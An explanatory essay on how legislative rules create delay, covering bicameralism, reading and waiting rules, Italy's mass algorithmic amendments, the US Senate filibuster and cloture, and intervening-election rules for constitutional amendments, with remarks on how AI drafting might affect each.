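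Four US states have changed the number of chambers in their legislatures, and Rogers (2003), in *The Impact of Bicameralism on Legislative Production*, counted the laws each passed before and after. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont each passed more laws on average after adding a second chamber, although the increase in Georgia was not statistically significant. Nebraska passed more after abolishing one. Adding a chamber can increase the number of laws because, as Rogers explains in Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points*, a second chamber can start bills as well as stop them. If each chamber approves 100 bills of its own and 60 of the other's, 120 bills become law, compared with 100 from a single chamber. Rogers warns against relying heavily on four cases spread over 150 years.

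Disagreement between chambers has a clearer effect. Rogers (2005), in *The Impact of Divided Government on Legislative Production*, found in data from many states that legislatures whose chambers were controlled by different parties produced almost 30 per cent fewer laws. A split between governor and legislature made no difference. States with divided legislatures may also have voters who want fewer new laws, so the party split may not cause the whole drop.

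Research on Congress usually also counts a president facing a Congress controlled by the other party as divided government, so it is weaker evidence about disagreement between the two chambers. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* covers all 17,663 public laws from the period and finds about 30 per cent fewer landmark laws under divided government, no substantive change in the number of moderately important laws, and more trivial ones. Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer, who went back to 1789, found that single-party control was associated with one more significant act per two-year Congress in the nineteenth century and four more in the twentieth.

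Only some researchers have measured time directly. In *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, Hughes and Carlson (2015) followed important bills from 1949 to 2010, defining these as the quarter of bills with the most coverage in a standard almanac of Congress. They counted the days from a bill's introduction to its final passage or, if it failed, to the end of that Congress. In *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, a summary of the study, they estimate from a sample of more than 2,200 bills that divided government adds roughly 60 days. The effect disappears when the parties are ideologically close.

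Requiring two chambers to agree therefore sets no minimum time for passing a bill. The chambers delay a bill only while they disagree about it, so a fast actor who can bring them into agreement faces little delay, and may use AI to persuade the legislators who are holding out. An election can end the disagreement by giving one party both chambers, but bills can still move slowly. The Affordable Care Act took 187 days when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A frightened public can end the disagreement faster by pressing both chambers at once, and legislatures have passed laws within days during crises.

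The second chamber also needs time to find out whether it disagrees. Brown and Garlick (2024), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, compared US state legislatures and found that chambers are most likely to examine each other's bills seriously where lawmaking is closer to a full-time, well-staffed job. In an earlier version, Brown and Garlick (2023) found that session length was an especially strong predictor. If AI doubled the number of bills in a state whose legislators meet for two months a year, they would have half as long for each, and the second chamber might pass bills that it would have stopped after reading them. AI summaries could save some of that time if members trusted them and sponsors hadn't written the bills to mislead the software.

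## Multiple readings and rules that make lawmakers wait

Two chambers that agree can pass a bill in a day, so many legislatures also have rules that slow lawmakers down even when nobody objects. The oldest of these rules require several readings of a bill. Newer ones require a wait between publishing a text and voting on it.

### The stages of a British bill

A bill in the British Parliament goes through five stages in each House. At first reading a clerk reads out only the title, and the House then publishes the text. Second reading is a debate on the bill's principle. In committee, members examine the bill clause by clause and vote on amendments. At report stage the whole House can amend the bill again, and third reading is a final debate on the resulting text.

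By custom, the Houses leave gaps between these stages. The House of Lords keeps the following minimum intervals.

| Stage | Customary gap before it |
|---|---|
| Second reading | two weekends after first reading |
| Committee | 14 days after second reading |
| Report | 14 days after committee, for long or complex bills |
| Third reading | three sitting days after report |

For a long bill, these waits add up to about six weeks. The Commons also leaves two weekends before second reading, but it usually holds report and third reading on the same day.

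The gaps are fixed waits, whereas the stages are mostly work time, because members must draft amendments, make speeches and listen to ministers' replies. The Commons normally votes to set a date by which a committee must finish a government bill, so a thousand extra amendments would leave less time for each one without lengthening the stage. The Lords has no such deadline, which is how a few peers could use up a whole session on the assisted dying bill.

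Because the intervals are customary, either House can shorten them, and governments have rushed urgent bills through every stage in a day. British courts don't inquire into how Parliament passed an Act, so only members can insist on the intervals.

### Waiting rules in the American states

Some US states put their waiting rules in the constitution, so legislators cannot remove them by an ordinary vote. Kentucky requires each bill to be read on three different days in each chamber. Colorado requires a bill to be read by title when it is introduced, and then "at length" on two different days in each chamber, unless every member present agrees to skip the reading at length. The separate days are a fixed wait, while the reading at length counts as work time because it lasts as long as the reader takes.

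In November 2016, California's voters adopted Proposition 54, which bars a chamber from passing a bill until its final text has been online for 72 hours. The chamber can waive the wait only if the governor has declared an emergency and two-thirds of its members vote to do so. New York has a similar three-day rule, which its governor can waive with a "message of necessity".

California's three-day waiting period restarts whenever someone changes a bill's text, so the public gets three days to read the version that legislators will vote on. A wait that starts when a member introduces the bill is easier to evade. In 2018, Kentucky legislators turned an 11-page sewer bill into a 291-page pension bill and passed it within six hours, according to a court filing by the Kentucky Attorney General (2018), who was suing to overturn it. The House had already read the sewer bill twice when a committee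 replaced all the text and kept the title. An AI model could now draft a 291-page substitute in an afternoon, so it matters more than it did when the wait starts.

### Who enforces the rule

The Kentucky Supreme Court struck down the pension law by seven votes to none (LEX 18, *KY Supreme Court strikes down pension bill*, 2018). The judges held that the bill had never had its three readings in either chamber. They accepted that a clerk need only read out the title if the full text appears at the same time on every legislator's electronic desk, but they kept the requirement that the readings take place on three different days.

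Many courts would not have looked at the evidence. Under the enrolled-bill doctrine, which the US Supreme Court adopted in 1892, a court treats the final copy signed by the chambers' presiding officers as proof that they passed the bill properly. This avoids conflict between the courts and another branch of government, and it lets people rely on a statute without checking how the legislature passed it. But it also lets officers who broke a rule certify that they followed it. Kentucky's court gave up the absolute form of the doctrine in 1980 and now allows outside evidence of a defect, according to Midpage's summary of *Bevin v. Commonwealth ex rel. Beshear* (2018).

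A court can also decline to judge the matter. Mississippi's constitution lets any member demand a full reading of a bill immediately before the final vote, and Democrats in the state House did so repeatedly in 2016 to slow the Republican majority. The Republican speaker, Philip Gunn, had a computer read the bills in a voice that some lawmakers nicknamed the "demon chipmunk". Democratic Representative Jay Hughes sued and said the computer read about 10 words a second. Gunn's lawyers replied that members could read any bill on paper or on a computer (Jackson Free Press, *Gunn Attorneys*). In 2017 the state's highest court ruled that it had no authority to settle the dispute (Pettus, 2017, *Clinton’s Phillip Gunn prevails in ‘demon chipmunk’*).

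### Colorado's reading by computer

In *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021), the Colorado Supreme Court faced nearly the same facts and reached the opposite result. The account below comes from that decision, including its two dissents.

In February 2019 Colorado's House passed a 2,023-page bill reorganising the state's laws on professions and occupations. A Senate committee approved it unanimously. On 11 March, Senator John Cooke, a Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, demanded that the Senate have it read at length. Republicans were in the minority, and their side later told the court that the aim was to stall the majority's other bills.

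Two staff members took turns reading the bill aloud for about three and a half hours. Then the Senate's secretary, Cindi Markwell, had staff load it onto computers, and four to six of the machines read different parts at the same time, each at about 650 words a minute. Republican senators asked her and the Senate president to slow the machines down, and both refused. The reading ended shortly after five that afternoon. Five computers running at that speed for four hours could read 780,000 words. A clerk speaking at 150 words a minute would need 87 hours to read that many, and the constitution calls for two such readings in each chamber.

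Cooke and two colleagues sued the next morning. A trial judge listened to a recording, could not make out a single word, and ordered the Senate to read the bill intelligibly. The Senate did so, and the governor signed the bill in April. The case continued because the judge's order also covered future bills.

The Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the Senate had not read the bill. Justice Carlos Samour, writing for the majority, looked up "read" in dictionaries from 1866 onwards and found that the noise met none of their definitions. He also relied on the purpose of the clause. The delegates who wrote Colorado's constitution had said they wanted readings "to afford protection from hasty legislation", and treating a babble of voices as a reading would have defeated that purpose.

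Justice Monica Márquez, dissenting, thought that "read" meant only "uttered aloud", and the computers had uttered every word. The clause does not mention speed, order or a human voice. She argued that the point of readings had been to inform members, not to slow them down, and that printing had made them largely ceremonial by the time Colorado adopted its constitution in 1876. Both parties had also sped up readings before. In 2003 a Republican majority had fifteen people read a 28-page bill simultaneously, and in 2017 a Democratic majority used about a dozen readers to get through a 600-page budget in half an hour.

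Justice William Hood, also dissenting, thought the court should have deferred more to the Senate on its own procedure. He added that if the purpose was delay, the Senate had achieved it by devoting seven hours of a 120-day session to one bill. The separate-days rule also prevented senators from speed-reading a bill and passing it on the same day.

As Hood's second point shows, the computers cut the work of reading from days to an afternoon but did not shorten the wait until another day. A legislature that wants a minimum delay should therefore specify days rather than rely on how long a bill takes to read aloud.

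The court majority's view of the purpose is also open to doubt. Nobody, including the bill's sponsor, demanded the reading to learn what was in the bill. A full reading had become a way for the minority to use up the majority's floor time, and a faster machine reduced the delay. Yet if the court had accepted the unintelligible reading, any legislative majority with a few laptops could have reduced the clause to a formality.

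The court upheld the trial judge's finding that the Senate had broken the constitution but reversed the order to read future bills "in an intelligible manner and at an understandable speed". In the majority's view, judges may decide whether a legislature complied but may not prescribe how it should comply. Hood thought the trial judge should not have intervened at all before the bill became law. After the ruling, Colorado's senators know that the method used on 11 March is unconstitutional, but not whether one computer reading at 300 words a minute would be allowed. Márquez predicted more disputes because of this uncertainty.

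### Eighty-two million amendments

Machines can also create work for a legislature. In 2015 Italy's government was trying to reduce the powers of the Senate, which were equal to those of the lower house, and the Senate had to approve the change. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, set out to obstruct the bill with a huge number of amendments. His team used three linked algorithms, according to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, which cited La Stampa. After someone wrote an amendment, the program moved a comma or swapped a word for a synonym, and each variation counted as a new amendment. In Calderoli's own simplified example, "pear" became "fruit" and then "vegetable".

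He began with 513,449 amendments in committee. Paper copies for all 321 senators would have weighed about 802 tonnes and cost 930,900 euros, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Emendamenti Calderoli stampati peserebbero 802.900 kg e costerebbero 1 mln di euro*. Electronic filing removed that obstacle. By his own count, he then filed 82,730,460 for the full Senate, though the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, put the number at 85 million. The League withdrew about 11 million before the debate.

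On 29 September, Grasso declared the remaining 72 million or so amendments *irricevibili*, meaning that the Senate would not receive them. The Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), the verbatim record, records his reasons. He avoided the usual term, inadmissible, because it implies a judgment on an amendment's content, which he had not made. His staff had managed to number and sort all the amendments, but he estimated that assessing 85 million would take about seventeen years. That works out to roughly six seconds each, working day and night. Accepting them, he said, would set a precedent for blocking parliament indefinitely.

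Luigi Zanda, who led the governing Democratic Party's senators, wanted a further rule requiring the proposer to sign every amendment by hand. This would have restored some of the proposer's manual work. At one signature a second, Calderoli would have needed more than two years to sign 72 million amendments. Grasso did not rely on the missing signatures, because the committee had already accepted unsigned electronic amendments.

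The opposition objected that Grasso had set no limit. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement said that a later president with a day to spare could call 1,000 amendments too many, and one with a few hours could refuse 100. Grasso replied that Crimi's own party had filed a reasonable 117, and that the difference between 117 and 85 million was objective. He was right about Calderoli's amendments, but his answer would not help a president decide whether 20,000 was too many.

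Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato, Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega* reported that about 383,500 amendments survived. The majority then used what Italians call a kangaroo, an amendment whose approval cancels many others, so that the Senate skips the votes on them. One kangaroo rewrote the bill's first article and threatened to eliminate 19 secret votes that the government might have lost. Calderoli called it an attack on democracy. The Senate passed the reform on 13 October, but voters rejected it in a referendum the next year.

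In Denver and Rome, someone with authority judged a procedure by its purpose rather than its wording. The right to propose amendments exists so that members can vote on changes, and nobody could have voted on 72 million. In Mississippi, the court declined to consider the rule's purpose, and the computer's reading stood. Software can easily satisfy the wording of such rules, so they keep working only if someone also enforces their purpose. That requires discretion, which can also be used to silence an honest opposition, as Crimi feared.

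### Obstruction with better software

Calderoli's program had no information about constitutions, and its amendments were easy to recognise because they were nearly identical. The Italian Senate has since tried out an AI system to help its staff manage amendments, some of which differ by only a few words, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*. A language model could write thousands of amendments that differ in substance, each with a plausible reason. Staff could not group those and reject them together, and a president would find it harder to call them an abuse.

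It is not clear that anyone has yet used AI-generated amendments to delay a bill. In late 2023 Canadian legislators proposed 19,600 amendments to delay one, and the security technologist Schneier (2024), in *Using AI-Generated Legislative Amendments as a Delaying Technique*, judged that AI had almost certainly written them. One of his readers pointed out that the Italian senator had managed far more without AI, so a large number of amendments is weak evidence that AI wrote them.

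Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other documents. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that the university's researchers found AI-assisted content in 243 of about 4,200 proposals at Westminster and in nearly 10 per cent of Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session, none of it disclosed by the politicians. These figures are estimates, since the researchers inferred AI use from the text. Written questions to British ministers doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives are struggling with a large number of AI-written proposals, many of them full of errors. These politicians may not have meant to obstruct anything, but someone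 who sends a drafting office ten careless bills still leaves it less time for everyone else's.

A limit on how many amendments each party can bring to a vote would avoid the need to guess whether a person or an AI wrote them. Grasso mentioned that Italy's other chamber, the Chamber of Deputies, already had a rule of this kind. Each party there picks its most important amendments, with the number set in proportion to its size, and the deputies vote on the main themes. A party with AI could still write millions of amendments but would gain nothing by it. However, the smallest parties, which often have the most to object to, would get the fewest votes on their amendments.

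## The filibuster and supermajority rules

In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can stop most bills without proposing an amendment, because ending debate takes 60 votes. Other institutions use supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority, to amend constitutions or renew emergency powers. The Senate applies its rule to ordinary laws, and a simple majority can get rid of it.

The rule matters because the Senate has no general time limit on debate. Senators can delay a vote by talking or threatening to, which is called a filibuster. The vote that ends debate is called cloture.

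### How cloture works

Under Rule XXII of the U.S. Senate's *Standing Rules of the Senate*, sixteen senators can sign and present a motion to end debate. The Senate votes on it two days later, an hour after it meets. Three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote yes, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. If the motion passes, the Senate can spend up to 30 more hours on the matter before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority.

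A contested bill usually needs two cloture votes, because senators can filibuster the motion to take it up and then the bill itself. Suppose the majority leader moves to take up a bill on a Monday and presents a cloture motion the same day. The table gives the earliest day the Senate could pass it.

| Votes for cloture | What opponents do | Sittings | Earliest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | give up their remaining hours | normal weekdays | Friday, day 5 |
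| 60 | use every hour | round the clock, including the weekend | Sunday, day 7 |
| 60 | use every hour | eight hours each weekday | Monday, day 15 |
| 59 | anything | any | never |

The 15-day figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, a 2017 guide to the procedure. In the round-the-clock case, the first cloture vote comes soon after midnight on Wednesday, and the 30 hours run out on Thursday morning. The second vote comes early on Saturday, and the last 30 hours end on Sunday.

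Supporters with 60 votes face a delay of one or two weeks, made up of a fixed wait and a capped period of debate. If they have only 59, the minority can block the bill. Supporters can try again, but repeated attempts can also fail, as all eight cloture votes on a campaign finance bill did in 1987 and 1988. A bill that never gets its 60th vote expires at the end of that Congress.

The 30-hour cap also limits what software can do for the opponents. Before 1979 the rule limited each senator to an hour of speaking after cloture but did not count time spent voting, so opponents delayed bills by proposing amendments and demanding a roll call on each. The Senate capped the total time at 100 hours in 1979 and at 30 in 1985. Senators must submit their main amendments by one o'clock on the day after the cloture motion, and an AI model could help one of them submit 10,000 that all bear on the bill.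 But a roll call takes at least 15 minutes unless the Senate agrees to shorten it, so there is time for only about 120 votes, and nobody has to decide whether the other 9,880 amendments were an abuse, as Grasso had to in Rome.

The same deadline could help a majority that drafts quickly. A senator can submit a complete replacement for the bill's text just before one o'clock, which leaves other senators almost no time to prepare amendments to it. Writing such a replacement overnight used to take a large staff.

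### Whose vote decides

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel set out a well-known model of the 60-vote rule's effects in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. In this model, the outcome depends on the senator who supplies the 60th vote, not the senator in the middle.

If the 100 senators are evenly spaced on the earlier scale of strictness, from senator 1 at position 1 to senator 100 at position 100, the 60 votes needed for a stricter law are easiest to win from senators 41 to 100. Senator 41 is therefore in effect a veto player. For a laxer law, the 60 votes are easiest to win from senators 1 to 60, so senator 60 has that role.

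If senators are numbered from 1 to 100 by how strict a law they want, and laws are placed on the same scale, a law at 45 cannot change when 60 votes are needed. Senator 41 refuses anything stricter, and senator 60 refuses anything laxer. Every law from 41 to 60 is stuck for the same reason, and Krehbiel called that range the gridlock interval. A law at 38 can move, but only as far as 44, which is as far from senator 41 as 38 is.

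A president with a veto can widen the interval. Suppose the president is at 20 and vetoes any stricter law. Overriding him takes 67 votes in the Senate, and the easiest to win are those of senators 34 to 100, so senator 34 decides whether the override succeeds.

| Rule for passing a bill | President | Laws that cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | agrees with the Senate | 50 to 51 |
| 60 votes | agrees with the Senate | 41 to 60 |
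| 60 votes | at 20, with a veto | 34 to 60 |
| 51 votes | at 20, with a veto | 34 to 51 |

The last two rows show that ending the filibuster under this president makes it easier to relax the law but no easier to tighten it. A majority that wants stricter laws would gain nothing from ending the filibuster until the president changes.

The model leaves out that real bills cover several subjects, so senators can trade one for another, and that nobody knows exactly where each senator stands. It still shows where a campaign would aim. Fifty-five senators already favour a law slightly stricter than the one at 45, so a campaign needs to win over only the five at positions 41 to 45. Someone using AI to write to voters could send everything to those five senators' states.

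### Where the rule came from

In November 2026, former Vice President Mike Pence called the Senate a "cooling saucer" and said the 60-vote threshold reflects what the founders had in mind (Cole, *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*). The saucer story is doubtful, as an earlier section explained, and the threshold is much younger than the Senate.

In *The history of the filibuster*, her 2010 testimony to a Senate committee, the political scientist Sarah Binder called the filibuster a mistake. In 1789 both chambers had a "previous question" motion, which the House later turned into a way for a simple majority to end debate. In 1805 Vice President Aaron Burr advised the Senate to tidy up its rules and called this motion unnecessary. The Senate dropped it the next year, with no thought of protecting minorities. The first real filibuster came in 1837.

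The Senate adopted cloture, a vote to end debate, in 1917. Republican senators had filibustered President Woodrow Wilson's plan to arm merchant ships, and Wilson denounced them as "a little group of willful men". Most Democrats on the committee that negotiated the new rule wanted a simple majority to be enough to end debate. They settled for two-thirds of senators voting in return for a promise that opponents would not block the change, and the rule passed by 76 to 3. In 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths of all senators for everything except changes to the rules.

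Koger disagrees about 1806 in *Aaron Burr is not to blame for the Senate filibuster*. The House kept its motion and still had far more obstruction than the Senate in the nineteenth century. A majority willing to reinterpret the rules overcame that obstruction, as in 1811, when the House decided that the motion ended debate, which it had not done before. Koger argues that senators could always have done the same, and concludes that the filibuster has lasted because enough of them wanted it. Binder replied in Washington Monthly's *Back to 1806* (2012) that the House could do this only because it still had the motion to reinterpret, whereas later Senate leaders could not cut off debate on their own reform proposals.

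Binder has the better explanation of how the filibuster began, but events since 2013 support Koger on why it continues.

### Whether it makes senators deliberate

Defenders of the rule have a good argument that doesn't rely on the founders. The rule keeps laws stable, which benefits people who have to plan around them. In Krehbiel's model, suppose one election moves every senator five points down the scale and the next moves them all ten points up. Under simple majority rule, a law at 50 would drop to about 45 and then rise to about 55. With 60 votes required, laws between 36 and 55 would be stuck after the first election and laws between 46 and 65 after the second, so the law would stay at 50. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, said in 2025 that without the rule, a majority would no longer need to build any consensus.

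Critics object that most senators may dislike the stable law. If the law is at 41, as many as 59 senators want it stricter but can't tighten it. The National Constitution Center's *Is Aaron Burr really the father of the filibuster* cites critics who quote Alexander Hamilton's warning in the *Federalist* about letting "a pertinacious minority" control the majority.

Neither argument deals much with deliberation, in the sense of senators discussing a bill and changing their minds, but some evidence suggests that the rule encourages bargaining. According to the Congressional Research Service, the prospect of a filibuster can persuade a bill's supporters to accept changes they don't want, even when they could probably win a cloture vote, because a long fight would use up time they need for other bills.

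There is less evidence that the filibuster encourages debate. Until the 1970s the Senate usually debated a matter for days or weeks before anyone sought cloture, but leaders now often file for cloture as soon as the matter comes up. Since the 1970s the threat of a filibuster has been enough to stop a bill, according to Bloomberg's *What’s the ‘Nuclear Option’ to Kill the Filibuster?* (2025). Opponents can also filibuster the motion to take a bill up, so 41 senators can prevent debate from starting, even though the rule is meant to protect debate.

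Requiring filibustering senators to speak would not necessarily curb obstruction. An AI model can write the speech, but a senator must still stand and deliver it. Yet an all-night session is at least as hard on the majority. The obstructing side needs only one senator on the floor, while the other side must keep a majority of the Senate nearby because the Senate can't do business without a quorum.

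Counts of cloture motions are an unreliable measure of filibusters. They include motions filed to manage the schedule or exclude unrelated amendments when nobody was filibustering, and they miss bills that the majority leader never brought up because a senator had threatened to object. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a definitive list of filibusters isn't feasible. For the same reason, nobody can give a reliable total of the bills the filibuster has killed.

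### Exceptions since 2013

The written rules are very hard to change, since ending debate on a proposal to amend them takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or up to 67. But a majority can change what the rules mean without amending them, a maneuver journalists call the nuclear option. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2025) explains that the presiding officer usually leaves it to senators to enforce the rules by objecting to a breach. A senator can therefore object that cloture on a judge's nomination, for example, needs only a simple majority. The presiding officer rejects this, because the rule says three-fifths. The senator appeals, a simple majority overturns the ruling, and the new reading becomes a precedent. Leaders choose a moment when the rules forbid debate on the appeal, so opponents can't filibuster it.

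Senate Democrats set a precedent on 21 November 2013 that let a simple majority end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. Republicans extended it to Supreme Court nominations on 6 April 2017. Both votes were 52 to 48. On 3 April 2019 Republicans cut debate after cloture on most nominations from 30 hours to two, and on 11 September 2025 they allowed the Senate to confirm nominees in groups. In *The Accelerating Assault on Minority Rights in Congress*, Rapallo describes the 2025 change as the latest step in what may be an accelerating trend against the minority party.

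Another exception in 2025 affected policy directly. The Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress its 60 days to examine major rules, also lets a simple majority of the Senate reject an agency's rule without a cloture vote. In May 2025 Republicans used it against federal waivers that let California set vehicle-emission standards stricter than the national ones. GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules, so the Act did not cover them. The majority went ahead anyway, which left the 60-vote threshold unchanged but reduced the number of decisions subject to it. The resolution against California's phase-out of new petrol cars passed by 51 to 44.

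Taxes and spending have had their own route for much longer. The law limits debate time on a budget reconciliation bill, so 51 votes are enough to pass it, although there are strict limits on what it may contain. Both parties keep looking for ways to fit more into these bills. In 2026, Republican Senator John Kennedy suggested using reconciliation for an election bill, according to Townhall's *John Thune Blames Influencers* (2026). Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026) reports that, after that year's elections, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed using it for some of her party's priorities.

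Because of these exceptions, a president whose party has 51 senators can fill the agencies and courts quickly, but Congress still needs 60 Senate votes to restrain those agencies by ordinary legislation, and more if the president vetoes the bill. If agency officials use AI to act faster, the 60-vote rule still slows Congress's efforts to check them.

### The Senate in December 2026

Kennedy's election bill was the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to show identification and to prove citizenship when registering. The House passed it, but it stalled in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. In late July 2026 President Donald Trump demanded that the Senate stay in session until it passed the bill or ended the filibuster. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, refused. "The votes are not there to do it," he said, according to *Thune Says Votes Aren't There for Filibuster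 Change* (2026), from the broadcaster Sean Hannity's staff. McCormick estimated that at least 10 to 14 Republicans would not vote to abolish the rule.

Thune also argued that Republicans could need the filibuster later to block Democratic bills, according to Hindustan Times' *Nancy Mace blames John Thune for not passing SAVE America Act* (2026). They will be in that position from January, when Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats after taking nine from Republicans in the elections of 3 November 2026. Thune told Fox News that the filibuster gives a minority a voice and that "We are going to be that minority", according to AMAC's *Six Weeks Left*, an opinion piece that attacks him for the remark.

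Democrats then came under the same pressure. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted the rule gone, ran against Chuck Schumer for the party leadership. He wrote to colleagues that he favoured debate, but that "extended debate is different than blocking legislation while sitting at home". Schumer won on 1 December. Mesa (2026), in the Newsweek report *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, writes that Schumer had refused to commit either way since the election. Asked about the filibuster at a press conference after his victory, he said that his caucus would discuss it "at great length", starting very soon, according to *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), on the conservative site RedState. Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, called the press conference a deflection.

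He may not have the votes. Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, so Democrats can lose at most five of their 56 votes. At least four Democrats have publicly opposed abolition, according to Independent Voter News' commentary *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Abolition would also gain them little at first, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and they are 11 votes short of overriding it. Their position is close to the last row of the Krehbiel table.

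Democrat Jeff Merkley and Republican Steve Daines propose a smaller reform. They would keep the 60-vote threshold, cut the 30 hours of debate to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. If the Senate sat eight hours each weekday, the shorter debate would move the final vote on a contested bill from day 15 to day 9. Merkley and Daines need 67 votes to adopt the reform.

### Expecting to lose

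A simple majority of senators could have ended the filibuster for ordinary bills at any time in recent decades, but each majority has kept it. The usual explanation is that senators expect to be in the minority again and will want the rule then. Democratic Senator John Fetterman campaigned against the filibuster in 2022 and defended it in 2026, writing that he now saw what state the country would be in without it.

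This restraint also depends on what each party expects of the other. A party about to lose power has little reason to keep the rule if it thinks its opponents will abolish it anyway. Republican Senator Ron Johnson wanted his colleagues to end the filibuster before they handed over the majority in January. But Democrats lose little by waiting until 2029, when they might have a president who would sign their bills.

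The two recent attempts to change the filibuster that came closest to a fight both concerned election law. In January 2022 Schumer asked the Senate to weaken it for a voting rights bill, but failed when two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans. The 2026 attempt concerned the SAVE America Act. Each party thought the other's bill would tilt future elections, and a majority that expects to write the election rules in its own favour has less reason to fear being in the minority.

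AI could weaken the restraint in another way. McCormick said he would consider ending the filibuster only for "a really big agenda", not for a single bill. Most parties used to be unable to prepare dozens of major bills before taking office, but a party with good drafting software could have them ready on the first day. The 60-vote rule would then block far more legislation, so a majority would have more to gain by abolishing it. A waiting rule in a constitution, like Kentucky's, is safer from this pressure.

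## Constitutional amendments that need a second vote or an election

Many constitutions protect their own text by requiring legislators to approve the same amendment twice, with an election in between. Voters can then remove the people who proposed a change before it takes effect. The length of the wait depends on when the first vote falls. In a country that votes every four years, a proposal approved soon after an election waits almost four years, while one approved just before polling day may wait only weeks.

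### How the rules differ

To amend the constitution, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must approve the same wording twice, with an election in between. The newly elected members can only accept or reject the text. The aim is to leave time for reflection, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. In 1976, the Riksdag resolved to publish an account of the pending proposals before every election so that voters know what is at stake.

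In Norway, members of parliament submit constitutional amendments during the first three years of a four-year term, and only the next parliament, chosen at the following election, votes on them. Denmark requires a referendum as well as an election, and the yes votes must be a majority and amount to at least 40 per cent of the electorate. The threshold was 45 per cent in 1939, when a new Danish constitution failed because the yes votes, though about 92 per cent of those cast, came from only about 44.5 per cent of the electorate.

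Most American states had an intervening-election rule in the nineteenth century, but many dropped it so they could amend their constitutions faster. Fifteen still had some form of it in 2016, according to research cited by Kelsey (2026) in *Scott v. McDougle*, a Virginia Supreme Court decision.

| Place | Between the votes | Majority needed | Referendum | Urgent route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until April 2027 | election | simple, twice | if a third of members vote for one | none |
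| Sweden, from April 2027 | election | half of all members, then two-thirds of all members | if a third of members vote for one | none |
| Denmark | election | simple, twice | always | none |
| Norway | election | no first vote, then two-thirds | none | none |
| Finland | election | simple, then two-thirds | none | a five-sixths vote removes the wait |
| Netherlands | election | simple, then two-thirds, in both chambers | none | none |
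| Virginia | election of the lower house | more than half of all members of each chamber, twice | always | a convention, called by a two-thirds vote |
| Pennsylvania | election | more than half of all members of each chamber, twice | always | two-thirds of each chamber in an emergency |
| Hungary | nothing | two-thirds of all members, once | none | not needed |

A government that can call an early election can shorten the wait, though it may lose that election. Norway's government cannot do this because the constitution requires parliament to serve its full term.

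### A Swedish amendment from start to finish

The new Swedish thresholds in the table come from an amendment that has just completed the full cycle. According to Ruotsi's *Defending Democracy*, it began with an all-party committee responding to democratic backsliding elsewhere in Europe.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | the committee publishes its final report |
| April 2025 | the government introduces a bill |
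| 1 October 2025 | the Riksdag votes yes for the first time |
| 13 September 2026 | Sweden holds its election |
| 4 November 2026 | the new Riksdag votes yes |
| 1 April 2027 | the amendment takes effect |

The two votes were 399 days apart, and the second came 52 days after the election. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026), a personal newsletter, gives the result as 284 to 61, which would also have met the new requirement of 233 of the 349 members. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigration party that had supported the outgoing government, opposed the change. Opponents had tried to force a referendum, but only 70 members voted for one, according to Riksdag figures, and they needed 117. From April, 117 members will be enough to block an amendment.

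Faster drafting would not have brought this amendment forward. The government took two years to turn the committee's report into a bill, and an AI model might have helped its lawyers do it in weeks. The Riksdag could then have held its first vote in 2023, but the second would still have had to wait until after the September 2026 election, unless the government had called an early one. In its 2022–23 session, the Riksdag first approved a change to the rules for dismissing the parliamentary ombudsmen, and it had to wait more than three years, until November 2026, to hold the second vote.

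Another package had a much shorter wait between votes. It put a right to abortion in the constitution, allowed the state to revoke the citizenship of some dual nationals, and made it easier to restrict criminal organisations. The Riksdag approved it on 20 May 2026 and again on 11 November, 25 weeks later. Voters had less than four months to consider it before the election. The old rule required the government to introduce a proposal nine months before an election but set no deadline for the first vote. The new rule normally requires that vote at least four months before election day, a deadline this package would have missed by a week.

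The second vote did not let members decide on each part of the package separately, and any change to the wording would have required another election. The Left Party and the Greens supported the abortion right but voted against the package because of its other parts, according to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution*.

### Four days in Virginia

Virginia's lawmakers tried to make the wait as short as possible. The state's constitution requires a second vote on an amendment after the next general election for the lower house, the House of Delegates. On Friday 31 October 2025, four days before that election ended, the Democratic majority approved an amendment that would let it redraw the state's congressional districts. The Democrats' map was expected to turn a 6–5 split between the parties into 10–1.

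But early voting had begun on 19 September, and more than 1.3 million people, about 40 per cent of the eventual total, had already voted. The legislature approved the amendment again in its 2026 session, and voters passed it in April by 1,604,276 to 1,499,393. On 8 May the state Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that the result was void.

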